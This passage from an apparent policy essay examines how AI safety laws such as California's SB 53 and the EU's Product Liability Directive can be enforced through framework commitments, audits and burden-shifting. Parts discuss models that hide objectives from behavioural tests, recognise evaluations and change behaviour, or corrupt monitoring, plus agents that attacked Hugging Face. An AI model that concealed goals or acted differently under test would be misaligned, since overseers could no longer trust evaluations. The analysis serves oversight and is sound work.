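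The ban on misleading statements exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Both conditions must hold. Suppose a developer announces that it monitors all its internal agents, but its logs show that it monitors only 60 percent of them. The executive who made the announcement believed it. If she asked the engineers and they gave her the wrong figure, the exception would probably protect the company. If she didn't ask anyone, the statement was probably unreasonable, and the state could win without proving that she lied. California courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to prove that it applies, so the developer would probably have to produce evidence that she checked.

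The exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply with the framework.

New York, Illinois and the EU use versions of the same approach. The EU's version is part of its voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code of practice |
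|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a plan | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Companies that signed the code |
| Who can read it | The public | The public | The public | The Commission's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Minimum contents | Required topics only | Much like California | Much like California | Capability tiers and a level of acceptable risk, chosen in advance |
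| Outside check | None required | A state office supervises | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | The AI Office supervises |

### Sentences an official can enforce

These duties make proof easier because an official can compare what the company wrote with what it did. To enforce SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, California would have needed experts to argue about the probability of a disaster. But if a developer's framework requires a certain test before release, the state needs to prove only that the developer released the model without running it. The evidence may still be inside the company, which is one reason Illinois will require auditors, but the official knows which record to ask for.

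How much this duty helps depends on how precisely the company writes its plan. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog that is critical of the developers. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 wasn't in force yet, but a court could have settled such a case by comparing the score with the limit and deciding whether the framework exempted coding models. A precise limit can also encourage a company to do the least it requires. xAI later released another model that scored 49 percent, just inside its limit.

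Google's framework is less precise. In it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a version of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied, and later said that it had done additional ones. It would be hard to deny that a score more than twice as high was a material increase, though lawyers could argue about what counts as "material" in many other cases.

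OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to comply with SB 53. The framework commits the company to complete an assessment of the framework "at least once every 12 months", which an official can easily check. Other statements are harder to enforce, such as that OpenAI "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". OpenAI could comply with the latter without consulting anyone.

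OpenAI's framework bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", unless OpenAI adds enough safeguards. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable, and it uses "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to determine whether a model has reached a risk threshold. To prove a breach, the state would probably need a document showing that OpenAI itself had judged the risk unacceptable. The framework's promises about paperwork are the easiest for an official to check, but those that matter most for safety leave the decision to OpenAI.

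### Changing a promise

A company can also remove a promise from its plan. Anthropic's voluntary safety plan, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed it to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Kaplan told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

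SB 53 did not prevent this. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes that document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The pledge to pause was therefore probably never part of the plan that California could enforce. Even if it had been, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the statute doesn't require the justification to be good.

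Companies need some freedom to change their plans, because a promise can turn out to be a mistake. Karnofsky's account suggests that this one gave staff a reason to underestimate what their models could do. The timing is harder to defend, because SB 53 seems to let a company weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and tell the public four weeks later. A legislature could require companies to publish a change at least 30 days before relying on it, except in an emergency. This would give employees, customers and officials time to object while the old promise was still binding.

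### The complaints against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, an older plan for managing severe risks. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developer or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the accusation and OpenAI's answer that it was "confident" it had complied.

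The dispute was about what the framework required. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It conceded that a reader might think a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require the safeguards for internal use, but said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown such autonomy, but admitted it had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

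OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out complicated sabotage. But the company announced this reading in the document it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also conceded in the system card that its after-the-fact monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate as a formal safeguard against these risks. If the Midas Project was right about the wording, the state would therefore already have had much of its evidence.

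SB 53 has no rule for how courts should read an unclear framework. In contract law, courts often resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the text, because that party could have been clearer. The same principle would work well for frameworks. A developer writes its framework alone and can correct it at any time, so it shouldn't benefit from its own unclear drafting. The legislature could add this principle to the statute in one sentence.

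The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In September it said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was still monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law. By early December it had not announced an SB 53 penalty over the release.

That month the Midas Project made a second accusation, described in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's new governance framework sets out three risk tiers for dangers including loss of control. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had published no tiers for three releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework still underpinned its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit the law. But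 according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't include a loss-of-control assessment.

This accusation looks easier to prove, because anyone can see whether a published report contains a rating. OpenAI has a possible defence, since its governance framework commits it to using the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to summarise any risk assessment it makes under its framework. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have published a summary. Otherwise, it would have to explain why an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for the danger its agents had demonstrated in July.

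California would also have to prove, from OpenAI's own training records, that each of these models was above SB 53's compute threshold.

### Deception law outside AI statutes

A company that puts its stronger promises in a voluntary document can still break the law by misrepresenting them. SB 53 bans any misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it appears. Older laws against deception also apply to smaller companies and to models below the compute threshold. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on one of these laws.

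At the federal level, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and would matter to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. Since the late 1990s it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which are a close parallel to AI safety frameworks. The main weakness is that for a first deception the FTC usually obtains an order, and it can seek large fines only if the company breaks that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

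A developer could reasonably defend against some FTC claims by arguing that people who use a chatbot to write emails don't choose it for its biosecurity plan. That argument is weaker against investors, who care whether a disaster could ruin the company. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, the claimant must prove that the company made a materially false statement intentionally or recklessly. But if the material falsehood is in the document a company files before selling shares to the public, investors can hold the company liable without proving fault.

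Investors have sued over safety claims before. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record, and the case settled for $265 million. But the money in such cases goes to shareholders, and the amount depends on how far the share price fell rather than on how many people the company endangered.

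Courts also usually dismiss deception claims over vague phrases such as "safety is our highest priority", because no reasonable person treats them as statements of fact. And a company that announces it is dropping a promise, as Anthropic did, isn't deceiving anyone about its future conduct.

### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

If the law punishes companies for breaking their promises, they have a reason to make fewer of them. Coglianese and Lazer show how this can happen with an example. A firm sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The expected value of planning is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected value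 of planning falls to minus $100,000 (0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million), so the firm would rather not plan, and if it already had, it would want to hide what it found.

SB 53 requires large developers to have a safety plan, but they can still write a weak one. Anthropic's separate compliance framework is the best evidence that this is happening. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework separate from its legal document and says the Preparedness Framework may go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause, but this is weaker evidence because its leaders cited competition as the reason and the pledge was probably outside the legal framework.

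Requiring safety plans to have certain minimum contents would prevent a company from avoiding a commitment by leaving it out. This would be better than not enforcing the plans, as in Massachusetts. Leaving plans unenforced makes sense if companies will carry out good plans for their own benefit, but frontier developers often won't.

The rules on chemical accidents show how to make a duty specific enough that a breach is clear. Massachusetts asks for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The federal Environmental Protection Agency instead requires written instructions for eight situations, including startup, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. An AI law could require each framework to name, for every catastrophic risk, a test, the result that triggers a safeguard, the safeguard and the executive who can approve an exception. A company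 that omitted any of these would be in breach as soon as it published the framework.

Gallagher reports an objection from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. Ball argues that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards may be a strength, because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. This is a good argument against putting a test score in a statute, but it is much less persuasive against making each company choose a score and publish it, which is roughly how the meat rules work. The company could still update its choice when the technology changed.

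Some companies would choose a very lax score. Publishing these scores would help a little, because customers and journalists could compare developers' limits. For the worst dangers, a government could also set a few limits itself. The Department of Agriculture did this for *Salmonella* in meat, but in 2001 a federal appeals court held that the department had exceeded its authority, partly because its test counted bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant. An AI agency would need clear statutory power to set such limits, and tests that measure something the developer controls.

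Gallagher suggests another model, based on financial accounting. An expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards that American public companies follow, and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. AI has no similar body yet, and creating one would take years, whereas a legislature could add a list of required contents to SB 53 in its next session.

Requiring safety plans to have minimum contents would also help the more careful developers, since a rival could no longer gain an advantage by promising less in its plan. In August, OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to go further, after lobbying against it the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter requirements might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. The law's revenue threshold would reduce that danger by exempting smaller companies.

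## Audits and inspections as evidence

A safety plan may commit a developer to particular tests, but outsiders can't tell from the published plan whether the developer ran them. Somebody has to check, and laws use several words for this. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) complains that the meaning of "audit" in AI law often stays vague. The main kinds of check differ in what they can prove:

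- An evaluation measures what a model does with a set of tasks. It can prove that the model has a dangerous ability, such as writing working attack code, but it reveals little about how the company behaves.
- An audit examines whether a company or product meets stated criteria, and someone outside the developer's own team carries it out. It can prove that the company broke a promise, provided that the promise was definite enough to check.
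- An inspection is an examination by an official with legal power to see records or premises. An inspector who arrives unannounced can prove what happens on an ordinary day.
- A certificate states that something met a standard when somebody checked it. It is weak evidence about any later date.

Suppose a developer has promised that a person will read the alerts every hour during hacking tests. An evaluation would measure how well the model can hack, but it wouldn't show whether the developer kept the promise. An auditor would compare the promise with the monitoring logs, and an inspector could walk in during a test and see whether anyone was at the screen. A certificate issued before a test wouldn't help a court decide what happened during it.

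### Four levels of assurance

Audits also vary in how much the auditor gets to see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to make these differences explicit.

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | In three weeks, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment |
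| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the workings of key systems; samples of logs; decision and incident records; interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years; full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
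| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs; checks on the chips; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has been trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote, they considered level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. They estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits, but the paper openly describes what each level misses.

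For enforcement, the step from level 1 to level 2 matters most. Level 1 auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, so they can't show that it failed to do what it said. Level 2 auditors can find gaps between policy and practice in the areas they examine, and can catch a company that reported only its favourable results. California would need this kind of evidence to prove that a developer broke its own safety framework. A $1 million audit is affordable for companies with revenue above $500 million, but it costs as much as SB 53's maximum fine. If California required such audits under the same penalty, a company fined for skipping one might pay no more than the audit would have cost.

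An accurate audit can still mislead people about the company as a whole. A developer has many models, including experimental ones and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, so a fully accurate audit of ChatGPT could have missed them. Companies also change filters, tools and monitoring settings after a model's release. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and their conclusions to lapse when the underlying facts change.

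### What tests of behaviour can't verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that ordinary testing cannot verify some safety claims, however well it is done. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. Evaluators mostly observe a model's outputs, but a model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same outputs as one without it, so a pass can't establish that the objective is absent.

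A regulator might start by estimating a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If models with hidden objectives pass the audit as often as models without them, a pass leaves the estimate at 10 percent. If the audit detects a hidden objective 30 percent of the time and never flags a model without one, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 7 percent (0.07 ÷ 0.97).

Recent models recognise tests more often, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that they "alter their behaviour accordingly" (quoted in Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*). Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, although failing one still counts fully against it.

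Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access needed to support a claim and the access outside testers have. They rate SB 53 worst of the seven governance documents they analyse most closely. They overstate their case by listing civil penalties among the things California dropped when it replaced SB 1047, because SB 53 does have penalties, though much smaller ones.

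An enforcer seldom has to prove that a model lacks a hidden objective. A breach usually consists of something an auditor can find, such as a dangerous ability without the promised safeguard, or a release without the promised test. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are enough to show bias or the presence of a capability. Auditors can also look beyond the model's outputs. For example, network settings showing that a test machine had no route to the internet are good evidence of containment, whatever the model's objectives. SB 53 requires developers to describe truthfully how they manage risks, which is much less than proving that a model has no hidden objective.

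The argument does apply to what companies claim. An auditor can check a developer's statement that it looked for hidden objectives and found none, but not a statement that the model has no hidden objectives. A developer that publishes the second statement based on behavioural tests may be misleading people.

Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside models. They cite an experiment with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, which caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be false if deception were rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 percent of them would flag 95 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones. An investigator should follow up those flags, but a court shouldn't treat one as proof. Seth and Sankarapu say that methods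 of this kind aren't yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' honesty comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit, and each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. The scheme already had safeguards that people often propose for AI. The regulator certified audit teams, limited each team to 15 plants a year, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2012, draft of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

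J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* describes a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants. In 233 plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of these auditors' readings, without telling the auditors when. In the second year, these auditors also earned bonuses for accuracy. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

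Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59 percent. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably never took all the measurements. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Plants responded by reducing their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

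Auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty. Raising fines for AI developers while letting them hire their own auditors could therefore make audits less reliable, because higher fines give a developer more reason to look for a lenient auditor.

More frequent inspections did less to reduce pollution than better audits. In a separate part of the trial, inspectors roughly doubled their visits, from two to four a year. They cited more plants for violations, but the preliminary results in the researchers' 2013 report to 3ie, which funded the work, show no significant fall in pollution. The researchers think this was because several steps still lay between an inspection and a penalty.

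The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't fully separate their effects, although those from the second year suggest that the bonuses helped on their own. The published version (2013) covers pollution, which auditors can measure with standard instruments against numerical limits, whereas AI auditors have few such limits. Random assignment would also make less difference with five to eight developers and a handful of qualified auditors. But a state could still choose each developer's auditor and charge the developer a fixed fee. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment and fixed fees, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

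### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has required audits of one kind of AI since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it every year for racial and sex bias, and must publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7.

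American discrimination regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose software scores 0.3 complies by publishing the score, although the employer may be breaking other laws.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The study could not establish that any of the other employers had broken the law, because the law covers software only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer without a report might use no such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the law, or might be ignoring the law. The study calls this ambiguity "null compliance".

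Nearly all the published reports showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Publishing a bad ratio can lead to a discrimination suit, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper (2026). Three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line were misdirected. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the city told one caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation. They work for a consultancy that offers help with these audits, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement, but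 the details they report are damning. The city agency had examined 32 companies and found minimal non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, some concerning the quality of the audits and the independence of the auditors.

*Null Compliance* interpreted the law as giving the agency no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the agency had this power but rarely used it. The agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

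SB 53 defines its scope by training compute, which is a fact about the model. This is better than relying on an employer's opinion of its own decision-making, but outsiders still can't see the compute totals. A legislature could require every company that trains large models to file a signed statement saying whether the law covers it, and why. An official could then easily prove that a company had failed to file, and any false statement would be on record.

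### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars show that a product can pass a competent official test with an exact limit and still break the law in everyday use. In the official American test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on in the laboratory but down on the road.

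In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on roads. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned the study, and the results came out in May 2014. Two of the cars, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed laboratory tests on rollers. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

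This proved that the cars polluted, but not that anyone had planned it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency withheld approval of the company's 2016 diesel models until it could explain why. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed supervisors and told the regulators that the cars behaved differently on the rollers. Volkswagen admitted the deception the next month.

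Volkswagen's software was strong evidence of intent, because an engineer has little innocent reason to write code that detects an emissions test and cuts pollution only then. Prosecutors also had internal messages and the cooperation of an engineer who had pleaded guilty, and they found that employees who expected an order to preserve documents had deleted them. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, so no jury had to infer the company's intent.

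Intent would be harder to prove against an AI developer than against Volkswagen. Somebody had to write the code that made Volkswagen's cars cheat on emissions tests, but a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company wanting it to. A gap between test results and real behaviour would show that the tests were unreliable, but to show fault, an investigator would need the training records and the messages of staff who noticed the gap.

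The regulators' methods would be easier to apply to AI. Testers could use a model through an ordinary customer account, without announcing themselves, and compare its behaviour with that of the version the developer supplied for testing. But none of the three state AI laws lets officials withhold approval of the next model.

### From an audit to a court case

An audit can produce accurate information that a prosecutor can't use. Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's test machines could reach the internet. That finding would give the state most of its case if the law or the developer's framework required isolated machines. If the framework promised only "appropriate" containment, the state would still have to show that the containment was inappropriate.

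An auditor who finds a violation also has to be willing to report it. If an unfavorable report would lose her a $1 million contract, and a second team rechecks one audit in five and always exposes a false report, the penalty for lying has to exceed $5 million to deter her. Few small auditing firms could pay that. Having the state choose and pay the auditor is a better remedy than fines because it removes most of her reason to lie. A ban on future audit work would also penalize firms too poor to pay a large fine, but in Gujarat the threat of decertification did little because the regulator's reviews of auditors were mostly a formality. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

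Liability for auditors can also be too strict. An auditor who could lose everything over an honest mistake will write reports too cautious to be useful. A fairer rule would punish auditors who knowingly or recklessly report something false, and protect those who followed accepted methods but missed something.

An auditor needs to pick her own sample of machines, because a developer that chooses them can show her only the ones that comply. When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. A statute could go further and make the refusal itself a breach, which would be very easy to prove.

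A court will usually want the evidence behind an audit report as well as the report itself. Vishwarupe and colleagues list what someone would need to check various safety claims. For a claim that outside testers found that a model gave no serious help with weapons, this includes the test protocol, the threshold for "serious" and the reasons for choosing it. Companies almost never publish the protocol or the reasons. The auditor could keep them confidentially for a fixed number of years, along with the network settings and her own notes. If the company's lawyers commissioned the audit, they might claim all of this is privileged, so a law that requires audits should rule out that claim.

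Brundage and colleagues also expect auditors to let companies fix problems before publication. This is good for safety, but readers of a final report that describes the machines as isolated might not learn that they weren't isolated in May. The auditor should have to record the original finding and its date, even if the public version leaves out the technical details.

Someone then has to act on the finding. Gujarat's extra inspections and New York City's hiring audits produced information that seldom led to a penalty. A law could require the auditor to send serious findings to the regulator, and the developer to fix the problem or explain itself by a deadline. Telling the developer also has legal value, because a company that received a written warning about an open connection can't later claim that it didn't know.

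### The White House accord and the EU's power to test models

The White House accord meets few of these conditions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the September agreement as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates. The December deadlines for an external auditor and for minimum internal standards came with three others, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists from the White House's statement:

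- By 31 December 2026, each company is also to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews its compliance.

According to the White House, as reported by The Jerusalem Post, the controls are supposed to ensure that models don't access other systems "in unexpected ways". That is a sensible priority after the break-ins of 2026. But the deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the standards, which are internal. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the hiring deadline by engaging a firm on 31 December and giving it access to one product.

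The accord could still do some good. It will create demand for auditors, and it requires each company to write down standards that others can later compare with its conduct. The companies could make it much stronger by publishing those standards and the terms on which they hired the auditors.

The EU's AI Act gives officials a power closer to inspection. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance when the documents the Office has requested aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses access risks the same fine as for other breaches.

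The Commission picks the evaluator, which avoids the conflict of interest found in Gujarat. This power also overcomes a developer's refusal to cooperate, which a voluntary audit can't do. However, the article concerns the model and doesn't itself mention interviewing staff. An evaluation could establish that a model can write attack code, but to learn whether managers knew, the Commission would have to use its separate power to request documents. The Commission must also give reasons for requesting access and set a deadline, so the provider has time to prepare. The Commission would be wise to compare the version it receives with the one ordinary customers use.

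### Whether audits give false assurance

Critics raise the serious objection that, without agreed criteria, an audit can make people feel safe for no good reason. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that New York City's rules specify what auditors must report but leave them to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could follow the rules and reach different results. The problem is worse for frontier AI because experts don't agree on how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it, and even a thousand clean tests can't rule out a rare failure.

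Misplaced trust can do great damage. Duflo and colleagues cite figures on collateralised debt obligations, which are investments built from bundles of other debts. The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave some of these its top rating between 2005 and 2007, and by mid-2009, 80 percent of that group had fallen below investment grade. Investors might have been more careful if the securities had been unrated.

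The objection is convincing against any audit that concludes a system is safe, but much weaker against an audit that checks facts. An auditor doesn't need a theory of acceptable risk to find out whether a developer ran the six tests it promised, whether the released model is the one it tested, or whether a person read the alerts. The developer's own framework supplies the criteria for these questions. If that framework is vague, a clean report will mean little, which is another reason for the law to require definite commitments.

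Legislatures should require audits that report facts now, and wait to require general verdicts until engineers have agreed on standards. Illinois has until 2028, when its audit requirement takes effect, to decide what its auditors should check. Each report should state its criteria, the access the auditor had and what the auditor didn't examine. These details would help courts when a developer cites a clean audit as proof of reasonable care. For example, if the auditors spent three weeks testing one public product, their report is no evidence that the developer was careful in a research environment they never saw.

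## Moving the burden of proof to the developer

An auditor can get evidence out of a company, but the state or the victim still loses if that evidence proves too little. When the developer holds the facts, a legislature has five main ways to change who loses.

| Method | What the regulator or victim no longer has to do | What they must still prove |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered disclosure | Find the evidence without the developer's help | Every element |
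| Presumption | Prove the presumed fact, such as a defect, unless the developer offers evidence against it | The facts that trigger the presumption |
| Strict liability | Prove fault, including what the company knew and how careful it was | The harm and its cause, and in product cases a defect |
| Certification by executives | Work out which senior person answers for a statement | That the statement was false and, for a crime, usually that she knew |
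| Licensing | Prove that a release is dangerous | That the developer released the model without a licence |

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to combine disclosure, presumptions and strict liability. The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, even if they were careful. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

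Suppose an AI agent wipes a German hospital's patient records in 2027, and a patient then receives a drug she is allergic to because the warning in her file has gone. The hospital can't claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. The patient can, and her case against the developer would run roughly like this:

1. She gives the court enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the hospital's log of the deletion and a doctor's report.
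2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its trials of the agent. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also make the developer present the evidence in a form she can understand.
3. If the developer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It presumes the same if she shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent such injuries, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Erasing a hospital's files during routine office work looks like an obvious malfunction.
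4. The court presumes that the defect caused her injury if such a defect typically causes injuries of that kind. The developer would dispute this, because an allergic reaction is some distance from a deleted file. She could then prove the link in the ordinary way, or use a further presumption for claimants who face "excessive difficulties" of proof and can show that the link is likely.
5. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions or prove a defence.

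The "excessive difficulties" presumption would help claimants more in some countries than in others. German courts normally have to be fully convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely would make a claim significantly easier to prove. The presumption would add much less in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities.

The developer owes the patient the same amount even if a doctor should have asked about allergies, because a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the developer's liability. It also can't escape liability by showing that the defect arrived in a later update, if it controlled the updates. Its best defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This is harder than showing that a reasonable developer would have missed it. If the agent had wiped the records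 in one test out of twenty, the defence would fail. The patient would only have to show that result, whereas a prosecutor would also have to show which executive had read it.

Failures at other hospitals could also help a claimant prove a defect. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty, according to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*. The same reasoning could apply to AI models, since copies of a model are even more alike than pacemakers.

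The directive has large gaps, though. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or damage to property used only for business. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The attack on Hugging Face would probably fall outside the directive on both grounds, because the victim was a company and the models were experimental.

### Which countries are ready

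A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and the deadline for passing them is 9 December. In late August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). At least four of the 27 countries have now passed their laws, and others with bills in parliament may have done so too.

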